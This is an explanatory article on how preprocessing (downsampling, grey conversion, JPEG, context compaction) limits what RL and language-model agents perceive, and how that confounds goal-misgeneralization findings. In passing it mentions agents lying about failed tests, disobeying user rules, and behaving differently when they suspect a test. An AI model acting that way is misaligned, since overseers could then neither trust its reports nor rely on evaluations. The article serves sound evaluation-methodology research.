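# How preprocessing changes what an agent can perceive in alignment experiments

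## What stands between the environment and the agent?

An AI agent rarely receives the raw output of its environment. A preprocessing pipeline, the software that converts this output into the model's input, may first shrink images, drop colours, skip frames, cut text into pieces or shorten a long history. Researchers in AI alignment, which studies whether AI systems pursue the goals their designers intended, infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. Those inferences can be wrong if the pipeline removed information the behaviour should have depended on.

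The clearest documented case of preprocessing hiding objects from an agent is a maze experiment. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went to the gem, as if colour mattered more to it than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, later found that shrinking the picture had made line-shaped objects invisible to the agent about half of the time. A later section covers this case in full, and this one describes the preprocessing steps that make such cases possible.

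### Two kinds of agent

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. The agent is the part of the program that picks an action at each step. After each action, the environment (a video game, for instance) changes, and the agent receives an observation, such as an image of the screen, and a reward, a number that scores the result. The policy is the rule that turns what the agent receives into its next action. In modern systems, a neural network computes the policy, and training adjusts the network to increase the total reward.

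In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) set the pattern for much of this research when they trained one network design on seven games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. The reward was the change in the game score, except that during training they replaced every gain with +1 and every loss with −1. This let them use the same settings for all seven games but left the agent unable to distinguish a small gain from a large one.

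A language-model agent is instead built around a model that continues text. The model becomes an agent through a harness, the software that assembles its input, runs its tools and manages its history. The agent observes text, such as a user's request, the contents of a file or the output of a command. It acts by writing text, either a message to the user or a request to run a tool. Developers may train the model with rewards, but it usually receives none while working on a task.

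### The chain from state to action

Both kinds of agent fit the same chain:

state *s* → raw observation *o* = O(*s*) → agent view φ(*o*) → action *a* = π(φ(*o*))

Here *s* is the full state of the environment, O is what the environment shows of that state, φ is the preprocessing pipeline, and π is the policy. The letter φ comes from Mnih and colleagues, whose algorithm applies a function φ to the recent history before passing it to the network. In the formal theory, O can also be random and depend on the last action. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, describes this more general version, the partially observable Markov decision process, and argues that the Atari games are examples of it, although a natural first reading treats the screen as the state.

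| | Atari game | Procgen maze | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| State *s* | 1,024 bits of console memory | Layout of the maze, position of the agent and the objects | Files and programs on a computer, and all that has happened in the task |
| Raw observation *o* | 210×160 colour image | 512×512 colour image | Full text of messages, files and tool outputs |
| Agent view φ(*o*) | Four grey 84×84 images | One 64×64 colour image | A list of tokens, with older parts possibly cut or summarised |
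| Action *a* | Joystick position or button | A move in one of four directions | A message or a tool call |

(Procgen is a suite of games that generates new levels automatically; the maze experiment used a modified version of one of them.)

Information can be lost at two points in this chain. The first is O, which leaves out whatever the environment never shows. Mnih and colleagues describe many states of the Atari emulator, the program that imitates the console, as "perceptually aliased" because one screen can belong to several different situations. The second is φ, which removes some of what the environment did show. The experimenters, or whoever wrote the software library they used, are responsible for that loss. From here on, aliasing means that two situations produce the same agent view. Because the policy has no access to *s* or *o*, it must respond to both situations with the same action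 or the same probabilities over actions, whatever the agent's goal.

### One Atari frame, step by step

*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows the console's memory, the colour screen and the network's input side by side. The memory contains the game's true state in only 1,024 bits, while the screen contains far more data but doesn't show all of that state.

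*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) lists the current operations between the screen and the network. The agent chooses an action and the software repeats it for four frames. It discards the first two frames and merges the last two, keeping the larger value at each point, because some objects in Atari games flicker and might be absent from any single frame. It then converts colour to grey with the formula Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, which reduces three numbers per point (red, green and blue) to one. Next it resizes the 210×160 image to 84×84 by bilinear interpolation, which computes each new point as a weighted average of neighbouring old ones. Finally it stacks the result with the three previous images. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the images are stacked because a single frame doesn't show velocity, so the network could not tell from one image of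 a ball which way the ball is moving.

A single colour frame holds 100,800 numbers (210 × 160 × 3), and the finished stack holds 28,224 (84 × 84 × 4). The stack covers sixteen frames of play, roughly a quarter of a second, so the network receives about one number for every 57 that the emulator produced. Eight of the sixteen frames contribute nothing to the network's input.

Much of what preprocessing removes is plain background, and agents play many of these games very well without it. But Mnih and colleagues shrank the images to save computation, and cropped them to a square because their GPU code expected square inputs. These reasons had little to do with what any particular game requires. Their resizing also went through an intermediate 110×84 image, a step that later pipelines dropped.

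The recipe has since become a default. Gymnasium, a widely used library of reinforcement-learning environments, converts Atari frames to grey 84×84 images by default when it preprocesses them (Farama Foundation, *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.atari_preprocessing*). Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rebuilt the Atari games partly so that researchers could test whether agents learn the intended task or a shortcut, and their standard setup keeps the frame skipping, the stacking and the small grey images. Castro adds that other settings vary between libraries. Losing a life ends the episode by default in two popular libraries but not in two others. A researcher who switches libraries may therefore change the experiment unintentionally.

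### One turn of a language-model agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the equivalent pipeline for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a user asks Codex to add a diagram to a project's README file, for example, the harness places other messages before the request. One states which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, others contain instructions from configuration files, and another names the current folder and command shell. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant) that indicates how much weight its content should have. A server then uses a fixed template to arrange the messages, descriptions of the available tools and a system message of its own into the final prompt, which the user ordinarily never reads.

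Next, software converts the prompt into tokens, the units of text that a language model receives, which are often pieces of words. Each token is an integer that points to an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model also replies in tokens, and its reply may contain a tool call, such as a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop continues until the model produces a message for the user.

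A single turn can involve hundreds of tool calls, but the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can use in one inference call, is fixed. Codex therefore compacts the conversation once it passes a certain length, replacing the earlier history with a shorter substitute.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers developers similar tools. Anthropic's *Context editing* explains that a developer can have the system clear old tool results once the prompt exceeds a threshold, by default 100,000 tokens. The system keeps the three most recent tool uses and replaces each cleared result with a placeholder. The company's compaction feature goes further by summarizing the history. In its worked example, more than fifty exchanges, totaling close to 100,000 tokens, shrink to a summary of two or three thousand. The model continues from whatever remains, and how much of the important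 content survives depends on the summary.

### Human view and agent view

The human view is the full-resolution scene or full text that the experimenter sees, and the agent view is the processed version that the model receives. Ramanauskas and Şimşek use these terms for the maze, where the human view has 64 times as many pixels as the agent view. The largest mazes are 25 squares wide, so a square that looks clear to a person is only two or three pixels across in the agent's input.

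The size of this gap is a design choice. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which also studies how agents respond to the colour and shape of objects in mazes, uses 8×8 grids and gives the agent 16×16 pixels per cell. Even at that size, the shapes have a low resolution, according to a caption in the paper.

When the gap matters, experimenters can easily miss it because the software raises no error. A stack of four 84×84 images has the correct format whether or not the ball appears in it, and the network will compute an action from any input in that format. Similarly, a language model will produce a fluent reply from a history that lacks the crucial line.

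Average scores may also stay high. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the maze agent may have learned a routine such as following the left-hand wall, which would lead it to a goal it could not see. In their simplified mazes, even an agent that moved at random usually reached an object before time ran out. It needed 96 steps on average, compared with 4 for a trained agent, so the success rate alone would have hidden most of the difference. A high training score is some evidence that the agent view contains enough for the training task. It is much weaker evidence that the view contains enough for a test with new objects, and tests of what goal an agent has learned often include new objects.

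Watching the agent does not necessarily show what it perceives, since the usual recording tools capture the human view. Gymnasium's video recorder takes its images from the environment's own rendering function, according to the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.rendering*, and the foundation's Atari documentation recommends the same method. For Procgen, a guide on the experiment-tracking site Weights & Biases has users change the rendering code so that it returns a separate display image when one is available and the agent's observation otherwise. A researcher who replays an episode to find out why the agent ignored an object will thus see the object on the screen, even if preprocessing removed it from the agent's observation.

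Transcripts of language-model agents have the same weakness. Anthropic applies its context edits on the server, before the prompt reaches the model, while the developer's application keeps the unedited conversation. The server reports how many tool results and tokens it cleared in a separate field of its response, so an evaluator who reads only the saved conversation would miss the edits.

### What experimenters infer from behaviour

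Alignment experiments use behaviour as evidence about something that can't be observed directly. For game-playing agents, this is usually the learned goal. For language-model agents, it may be honesty, such as whether the agent admits that a test failed, or obedience to a rule the user set at the start. These inferences depend on the relevant fact having been in the agent view. If the harness had already cleared the test output, or a summary had left out the rule, the full transcript could look just like that of an agent that lied or disobeyed.

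The most important inference for the maze concerns goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a platform game in which a coin always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully and ran to the right end, generally ignoring the coin. The researchers contrast this with a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible.

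They also give a formal definition. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward in the new setting is low and yet the agent's path τ is more probable under a mixture of goal-directed agents than under a mixture of policies that optimise nothing. One can then ask which goal best explains the path:

P(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) · P(R)

R is a candidate goal, written as a reward function over states and actions, and P(R) is its probability before anyone has seen the path. A popular choice makes p(τ | R) proportional to exp(R(τ)), so a path supports a goal more strongly the more reward it would earn under that goal. Neither O nor φ appears in this expression. A path that passes by the red line therefore counts equally against the goal "reach the line" whether or not the line was in the agent view. Langosco and colleagues mention the alternative of training agents on each candidate goal and comparing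 their paths, but consider it intractable in practice. This would take the pipeline into account if those agents had the same view. The researchers computed the formal quantities only for a small grid world. For the maze, they argued less formally that a plausible substitute goal, reaching the yellow object, fitted what the agent did.

In the slides for their conference talk, Langosco and colleagues illustrate a capability failure with an agent whose observations they had corrupted by changing the contrast, next to a panel headed "What the agent sees". An agent that walks past a red line because downsampling erased it likewise seems closer to a capability failure than to goal misgeneralization, but viewers cannot tell which of the two occurred from a video of the human view.

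## When does lost information change a conclusion about goals?

Every preprocessing pipeline discards something, and most of what it discards has no bearing on the experimenter's conclusion. To find the exceptions, it helps to write out the reasoning behind a choice test such as the maze experiment:

1. The agent could perceive both options.
2. It was able to reach either of them.
3. It usually went to one of them.
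4. Therefore, it was aiming at that one.

Langosco and colleagues gave evidence about which objects their agent could reach and which it chose. It went to the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102), not counting cases in which it had to cross the red line to get there. They did not report checking that both objects appeared in the image the agent received. If preprocessing erased one of them, the agent may still have been able to reach both and favoured one, but the conclusion about its aim does not follow.

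Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, studied a parallel problem in inferring what people value. In one example, an agent walks through a grid of restaurants that includes a closed noodle shop. If the agent strongly believes the shop is open, its path is evidence of how much it likes noodles. If not, "the Noodle Shop's utility does not matter", because the path is equally probable however much the agent likes noodles. Evans and colleagues therefore infer beliefs and preferences together. They warn that an observer who treats systematic errors as random noise may conclude that an agent dislikes an option it prefers.

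### Aliasing and the limit on recovery

If two states s₁ and s₂ are aliased, a memoryless policy, which chooses its action from the current view alone, must treat them alike:

φ(O(s₁)) = φ(O(s₂)) ⟹ π(a | φ(O(s₁))) = π(a | φ(O(s₂))) for every action a

The maze agents had no memory, because Langosco and colleagues used neither a frame stack nor an LSTM, a type of network that carries information from one step to the next. Suppose s₁ is a maze with a red line in one corner, s₂ is the same maze with that corner empty, and the agent's view of both is identical. The agent then moves with the same probabilities in both mazes, so we can't infer its attitude to red lines from its movements.

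Memory can help an agent recover missing information. Castro notes that when observations are incomplete, policies that use only the current observation are generally not optimal, and that an agent can instead keep a running estimate of the state or use several recent observations. Two situations are then indistinguishable only if the agent remembers the same sequence of views in both. But memory doesn't help with an object that never appears in any view.

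A theorem from information theory, the data-processing inequality, makes the limit general. Let S be the feature that matters, such as whether the maze contains a red line. The pipeline has access to S only through the raw observation *o*, so

S → *o* → φ(*o*), and therefore I(S; φ(*o*)) ≤ I(S; *o*)

Here I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Processing an observation can preserve or reduce the information in it about S, but cannot add any. If a line is equally likely to be present or absent, a raw image that shows it clearly carries one bit about its presence. If the agent's view looks the same in both cases, it carries no information about the line's presence, and a larger network or longer training will not restore it. The agent's actions depend on S only through the view, so they cannot carry more information about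 S than the view does.

### Removed and obscured signal

Preprocessing can also obscure a signal, leaving it in the agent view in a form that the model cannot use well. A signal is removed only if no method could recover it from that view.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek describe a black line on a black background as entirely invisible. The signal has been removed, because the pixel values are the same with or without the line. Flipping an image vertically removes no information, since a second flip restores the original, but it can be just as disruptive. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world. When they flipped its observations vertically, the agent got stuck near the top of the map.

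*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) formalizes this distinction. In its example, an intercepted coded message has high mutual information with the opponent's plans but is useless to someone who lacks the computing power to decrypt it. The paper proposes a measure called predictive V-information, which counts only the information that a particular family of models, V, can use for prediction. By this measure, processing can increase information, since decrypting the message makes its contents usable.

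The paper says this violates the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the measure to datasets, argues that it doesn't, because processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is mostly about wording, since the inequality holds for mutual information but not for V-information. For the same reason, preprocessing often helps agents even though it can never add information about the scene.

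Whether preprocessing removed a signal or only obscured it affects how far a result generalises. No agent with that pipeline could have responded to a removed signal, whatever its goal. But if the signal was only obscured, the lack of response may be specific to one model, and a larger or better-trained model might do better with the same images.

### Which losses are harmless?

Research on state abstraction, which merges states that an agent can treat alike, offers a way to test whether losing information is harmless. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, compared several types of merging for Markov decision processes, the standard model in which an agent observes the full state. The most permissive type merges states whenever they share the same best action. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits them with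 showing that this makes the problem as small as possible without losing the optimal policy. For instance, if two mazes differ only in background texture, the best move is the same in both, so a pipeline can erase the texture without harming the task.

The importance of a detail may change during a task. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, used a simulated taxi that must collect a passenger and drive to a destination. The destination does not affect the best action until the passenger is in the taxi, so omitting it from the agent's view would be harmful only after that point.

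A view can contain enough information for an agent to act well but not enough for it to learn to do so. In a toy example from Jong and Stone, an agent first chooses between an action that gives a reward of 0 and one that gives a reward of 1. The first action leads to a state where the agent can then get 3, while the second leads to a state where it can get at most 1. If the two later states are merged because the same action is optimal in both, both first actions appear to lead to the same state. The agent then learns to take the immediate reward of 1 and ends with a total of 2 instead of 3.

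Walsh, Li and Littman state in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* that if merged states share only their best action, planning and Q-learning (a method that estimates the value of each action) can both end in a suboptimal policy. If the states also share the value of that action, the resulting policy is optimal. They add that policy search, which adjusts the policy directly, may still work when the states share only their best action. According to *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017), merging states whose optimal action values differ only slightly still gives nearly optimal behaviour.

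### Harmless in training, fatal in the test

All of these results assume a single, fixed reward function. Testing which goal an agent has learned means comparing at least two reward functions, and states with the same best action under one may have different best actions under another. Tests also tend to include states that never occurred in training.

In a hypothetical experiment, an agent is trained in a corridor with a left arm and a right arm. One arm contains a yellow line and the other is empty, and the agent earns a reward for reaching the line. In the test, one arm contains a yellow gem and the other a red line. The pipeline shrinks every yellow object to a single yellow dot and turns red into the colour of the floor.

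| Phase | Left arm, right arm | Agent view | Best action if the goal is yellow | Best action if the goal is a line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Yellow line, empty | Dot, floor | Left | Left |
| Training | Empty, yellow line | Floor, dot | Right | Right |
| Test | Yellow gem, red line | Dot, floor | Left | Right |
| Test | Red line, yellow gem | Floor, dot | Right | Left |

Losing this information is harmless during training, because the two training states produce different views and an agent that always walks to the dot earns the maximum reward. But each test state produces the same view as one of the training states, so the agent will walk to the gem every time, whether its designers described its goal as "reach yellow" or "reach a line".

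Now suppose an experimenter watches the human view and assumes that an agent with either goal would reach its preferred object nine times out of ten. Starting from even odds, one visit to the gem gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of "reach yellow". Ten visits in ten independent trials give odds of 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. If the experimenter calculated from the agent view instead, both goals would predict the same path and the odds would stay even, however many trials there were. Collecting more data only makes the first experimenter more confident. (If the red line had been visible in some of the trials, those trials would still count as evidence.)

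### Four routes to a confound

The corridor example combines several faults that can also occur separately, and they cast doubt on different parts of the conclusion.

If the pipeline hides a feature throughout training, the agent cannot learn that the feature matters. Clipping rewards, as in the Atari experiments, can have the same effect. The experimenter may then be right that the agent has learned an unintended goal but wrong about why. Langosco and colleagues expect that when two goals fit the training data, which one the agent learns depends mostly on the inductive biases of the model and training algorithm, meaning their built-in tendency to favour some solutions over others. If the pipeline has already erased the cue for one of those goals, these biases have little influence on the outcome.

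Information loss that occurs only at test is more damaging to the conclusion. The agent may have learned the intended goal from clear images but been unable to act on it at test because preprocessing removed the new object from the image. This could happen if a yellow line stood out from the background after resizing but a red one did not. The experimenter would then record a preference for the other object, even though it was the only one the agent could see.

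A mismatch between training and test views can cause trouble even if both contain the object. For example, an experimenter might switch to a software library that resizes images differently. The flipped observations in the sphere world are an extreme case, and the agent failed too obviously for anyone to think it had a new goal. With a milder mismatch, the agent could still navigate well but fail to recognize one object, which would look much more like a change of preference.

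An experimenter who judges by what people see can misdescribe an agent's choice even when preprocessing has removed nothing important. People see yellow as one colour, but the maze agent receives it as high values in separate red and green channels, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain. If the agent's policy responds to only one of those channels, "the agent prefers yellow" may be a poor description of it.

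### Does an agent that cannot see the object count as misgeneralizing?

The answer depends on the definition of goal misgeneralization. The formal definition from Langosco and colleagues builds on *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which compares two ways of explaining a system's behaviour. An observer can describe the system as a device, which maps inputs to outputs by a rule, or as an agent, which optimises something. A thermostat fits both descriptions about equally well, since it can be described as following a rule for switching on the heating or as aiming to keep a room near a set temperature.

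To choose between the descriptions, the observer calculates how probable the path τ is under each:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

The first sum runs over possible goals R and the second over possible devices d. The weights η give how plausible each goal or device was beforehand. Goal misgeneralization requires low reward in the new setting and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over the policy's paths.

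Langosco and colleagues tested this on a 20×20 grid. They compared the negative logarithms of the two probabilities, where a lower number means a more probable path. For paths that led to the goal's old position after the goal had moved, the values were 14.1 for the agent description and 30 for the device description. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route, the values were 72 and 69, so the device description fitted slightly better. They acknowledge that useful weights for goals are hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

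There is a good case that a competent agent that cannot see the intended object satisfies this definition, since neither condition mentions perception. An agent that walks efficiently to the gem earns no reward for reaching lines, and "reach the gem" explains its path better than most devices would. Langosco and colleagues introduce the concept with an agent that "might not recognize the coin" in a new position and competently goes to the wrong place. They also worry that an agent that capably pursues an incorrect goal can do more damage than an incompetent one, which is true whatever caused the error.

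However, whether an agent satisfies the definition depends on how it moves. One of the devices that Orseau and colleagues describe follows walls, much like the routine the maze agent may have learned. If an agent reached the gem that way, the device description might fit its behavior better than the agent description, and the result would count as a capability failure.

The case against rests on a stricter definition from Shah and colleagues, which also requires that the model be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test setting. If it is not, they call the result a capability generalization failure. They provisionally count a model as capable of a task if developers can quickly tune it to do the task well, compared with teaching it from scratch. Their example is a flight-booking assistant that receives only the cost, the number of stops and whether any flight is at night. It is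 not capable of choosing the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because that would require a feature it does not have.

Under this standard, the answer depends on whether preprocessing removed the signal or only obscured it. If a line is completely missing from the agent's view, no amount of tuning will lead the agent to it, so its behaviour is a capability failure. If the line is faint, a little tuning might be enough, and the behaviour could still be goal misgeneralization. In their main example, the sphere world, Shah and colleagues avoided this problem by including the agent's past reward in its observations. The company's summary of the work, *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), stresses that the agent could observe the negative reward and still followed the wrong guide.

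The broader definition is adequate for predicting what an agent will do with the same pipeline, since the agent will keep missing red lines whatever the reason, but not for claiming which goal training produced. The inequality p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) shows only that the path looks directed at some goal. Identifying the goal requires comparing the individual terms p_agt(τ | R). Orseau and colleagues calculate the probability of a system's actions given its inputs, so the comparison is reliable only if the observer is right about what those inputs were. In the grid calculation, Langosco and colleagues stipulated that agents' observations included the goal's position. That assumption was safe because they had built the grid world for the purpose, but in the maze, where the inputs were shrunken images, an observer would have had to check it.

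## What do resizing, colour conversion and image compression remove?

Resizing, colour conversion and compression use fixed arithmetic, so an experimenter can often calculate before a test whether an object will still be visible afterwards. This depends on the object's thickness, position and colour, and on the software's default settings.

### Shrinking 512 pixels to 64

When a pipeline shrinks a 512×512 image to 64×64, as in the maze experiment, each new pixel replaces an 8×8 block of old ones. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour sampling, copies one pixel from each block and ignores the other 63. Because it copies only one row in eight, a horizontal line *w* pixels thick at a random height, where *w* is less than 8, appears at full contrast with probability *w*/8 and otherwise disappears completely. For a line 4 pixels thick, each outcome is equally likely.

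Area averaging gives each new pixel the mean value of its block. A line that fits inside one row of blocks shifts that mean by *w*/8 of the line's contrast. If the line straddles two rows, that shift is split between them. The line therefore nearly always leaves a faint trace.

When resizing averages blocks of pixels, rounding can erase a faint line. If a one-pixel horizontal line crosses a block eight pixels high and is only 3 brightness levels above its background, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, it raises the block's mean by 0.375, which rounds to zero. Averaging also removes the line's exact position, since a line at the top of a block produces the same mean as one at the bottom.

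Bilinear interpolation comes in two versions. The fixed-width version computes each new pixel from only the nearest old pixels, however large the reduction. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (Shocher, 2026) gives a formula for the usual alignment of the two grids, which for an eightfold reduction places new row *n* at position 8*n* + 3.5 in the old image. That row is the average of old rows 8*n* + 3 and 8*n* + 4, and the other six rows in each block of eight have no effect. The second version widens the filter in proportion to the reduction, so every row contributes.

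The table shows what happens to a white line one pixel thick on a black background.

| Method | Chance that the line leaves a trace | Brightness of the trace (original 255) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 12.5% | 255 |
| Bilinear, fixed width | 25% | 128 |
| Bilinear, widened | 100% | 18 to 30 in the brighter of two rows |
| Area averaging | 100% | 32 |

These chances apply to a line placed at random. An object that stays in one place is either always visible or always missing, so repeating a test with the same layout won't reveal the problem.

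Smaller reductions remove less detail. The Atari pipeline shrinks 210 rows to 84, a factor of 2.5. At that scale, a fixed-width bilinear filter ignores every fifth row of the screen. An object one row tall could vanish, but one that is two rows tall would always leave some trace.

By the sampling theorem, capturing a repeating pattern takes more than two samples per repetition. After an eightfold reduction, the samples lie 8 pixels apart, so only patterns that repeat over more than 16 original pixels can come through correctly. Finer patterns may turn into false ones. Under nearest-neighbour sampling, stripes that repeat every 8 pixels become a plain surface, and stripes that repeat every 9 pixels become broad bands that repeat every 72. Engineers call this false pattern aliasing, a separate meaning from the aliasing in which two situations share a view.

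Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) explain in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* that the standard way to prevent false patterns when shrinking an image is to blur it before sampling, with more blur for larger reductions. Blurring prevents these patterns by removing fine detail.

### Libraries that resize differently under the same name

Parmar and colleagues shrank a picture of a circle by a factor of 8 with several software libraries. The Python library PIL widened its filters to match the reduction. OpenCV, TensorFlow and PyTorch did not do this by default, and their results contained severe artifacts, even when the resizing method had the same name as in PIL.

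The team then measured the effect on photographs of faces shrunk from 1024 pixels to 299. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images by the features that an image-recognition network extracts from them. Identical sets score 0. Compared with images resized by PIL's bicubic method, those resized by PIL's bilinear method scored 0.64, by PyTorch's bilinear method 4.36 and by nearest-neighbour sampling 7.43. Changing the library therefore affected the score far more than switching between bicubic and bilinear within PIL. Researchers were using FID to rank image generators, and recent generators typically differed by less than 1 on these faces.

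Those were the defaults in 2021, and a researcher's installed version may differ. OpenCV and Pillow, the maintained version of PIL, also round differently, according to *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021). The difference is hard to notice in real photographs but can make a trained network predict wrongly. Shocher adds that halving an image twice generally gives a different result from reducing it to a quarter in one step, which is relevant when a harness shrinks a screenshot and the model provider shrinks it again.

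The choice of resize algorithm may not always matter. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) reports that common algorithms gave identical results in tests of how accurately Claude clicks on a screen. This is plausible for mild reductions, such as from 1920×1080 to 1280×720, where the factor is only 1.5 and even a fixed-width bilinear filter uses every row of the original image.

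No resizing method preserves every difference between images, because the smaller image has fewer numbers to store them in. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) constructed pairs of images that had opposite correct answers to the same question but were bit-for-bit identical after a vision-language model's own preprocessing. The model gave exactly the same output for both images in all 18 pairs they scored, but in none of 18 control pairs. By the data-processing inequality, no further reasoning about the same input can distinguish the images in such a pair, though a higher-resolution crop could. Because the researchers constructed these pairs deliberately, the result does not show how often ordinary images become identical after preprocessing.

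### Converting colour to grey

Grey conversion can erase an object of any size, because the weighted sum used for Atari frames gives many different colours the same grey:

- bright red (255, 0, 0): 0.299 × 255 = 76.2
- medium green (0, 130, 0): 0.587 × 130 = 76.3

If a red and a green both round to grey level 76, a red key on a green floor would be obvious to the experimenter but invisible in the agent's view. Yellow (255, 255, 0) becomes 226, so it remains easy to distinguish from that red. About 16.8 million possible colours map to 256 greys, an average of 65,536 colours for each grey.

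Which colours become the same grey depends on the conversion formula. Hafner (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning From Raw Pixels in Doom*, trained agents on a shooting game after shrinking its frames from 160×120 to 80×60 and taking the plain average of the three colour channels. With this formula, the red and green above become distinct greys, 85 and 43, but full-strength red, green and blue all become 85.

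The loss of colour could have mattered in Hafner's level, where rooms with health items have red entrances and rooms with weapons have blue ones. The agents sometimes slid backwards along a wall into a weapon room, but Hafner found no test episode in which they entered a health room this way. He suggests that they had little reason to seek health because dying carried no penalty. The grey images alone don't explain this difference well, since an agent that couldn't tell the entrances apart would have no reason to favour one kind, unless the layout steered it there. But to conclude that the agents valued weapons above health, we would first need to know whether the two entrances looked different in the grey frames.

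Hafner judged, based on human testing, that the processed images contained enough information for successful play. This is a sensible precaution, and few experimenters' reports describe even this much. But it only tests whether people can play the game as a whole, and a person might play well without noticing which entrance was which.

### JPEG compression

JPEG, the common format for photographs, reduces file size by discarding detail that people are unlikely to miss. As Parmar and colleagues describe, the software first separates brightness from colour and stores the colour at a lower resolution. It then divides the image into blocks of 8×8 pixels, expresses each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of every pattern. Weak, fine patterns often round to zero, which removes them permanently. A quality setting controls how coarse the rounding is, but even the maximum setting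 of 100 loses some information.

Like grey conversion, JPEG compression most degrades objects that differ from their background only in colour. The red key and the green floor have the same brightness, so they differ only in the colour information, which JPEG stores at lower resolution.

Changes that people can't see may still be large for a neural network. When Parmar and colleagues saved 256-pixel photographs of faces at PIL's default quality of 75, the FID between the compressed and uncompressed versions was about 21. Images from StyleGAN2, a strong generator at the time, had an FID of only about 3 against real faces. The effect of compression was larger for smaller images.

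Compression can also be a confound. The same researchers trained a generator on photographs of churches stored as JPEGs. Compressing the generator's output improved its score from 4.00 to 3.48 because the output then matched the file format of the training data.

In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) report a similar fault in datasets for detecting AI-generated images. In GenImage, a large dataset of this kind, the real photographs were JPEGs and the generated images were in a lossless format, so a detector could score well by recognising traces of compression. After the researchers removed this bias and a related one in image size, two types of detector improved by more than 11 percentage points on images from generators they had not trained on.

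Image compression could also confound an alignment experiment. Suppose researchers want to know whether an agent behaves better when it suspects a test, so they compare its behaviour on real screenshots saved as JPEGs with its behaviour on mock-ups saved without loss. If the agent behaves differently, it may be responding to illegible text in the JPEGs rather than to a suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Vision* guide warns that heavy JPEG compression can make text difficult to read, especially after several rounds, and advises developers to inspect the images they actually send.

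### Learned image codes

Some agents receive a code that a neural network has computed from the image. One such network, an autoencoder, learns to compress each frame into a short code and rebuild the frame from it. Its training usually penalises errors across all pixels, so errors in a large patch of wall can add more to the penalty than errors in a small object that determines the game's outcome.

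Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent to drive a simulated racing car using 64×64 colour frames that an autoencoder had compressed from 12,288 numbers to 32. The agent was rewarded for visiting road tiles, but the autoencoder failed to reproduce them. In a separate Doom task, their autoencoder reproduced the irrelevant brick pattern on the walls. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that training a network without reference to the task gives it no way to select the details that will be useful for that task.

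The driving agent nevertheless averaged 906 points, where 900 counts as solving the task. It could collect the tiles just by following the road, so the missing information didn't show up in its score. If an experimenter later placed tiles away from the road and the agent ignored them, it would be wrong to conclude that the agent cared only about roads, because the code may never have represented tiles.

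A bad reconstruction does not prove that the information is missing, though. Cakiroglu and colleagues note that decoding a fact from a model's internal representation is evidence that the fact is there, while failing to decode it may only mean that the decoder is inadequate. The missing road tiles could in principle be present but obscured.

Small objects are especially easy to lose. Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, trained agents inside SimPLe, a learned simulator that predicts the next frames of a game. In Atlantis and Battle Zone, the bullets were so small that they tended to disappear from the predictions. A bullet of 2×2 pixels fills 4 of the 33,600 pixels on an Atari screen, so leaving it out barely affects the average error. The bullets were on screen when the agents played the real game, but had often been missing in training.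 An agent might therefore fail to dodge because it never learned what bullets do, and a viewer could mistake this for indifference to being hit.

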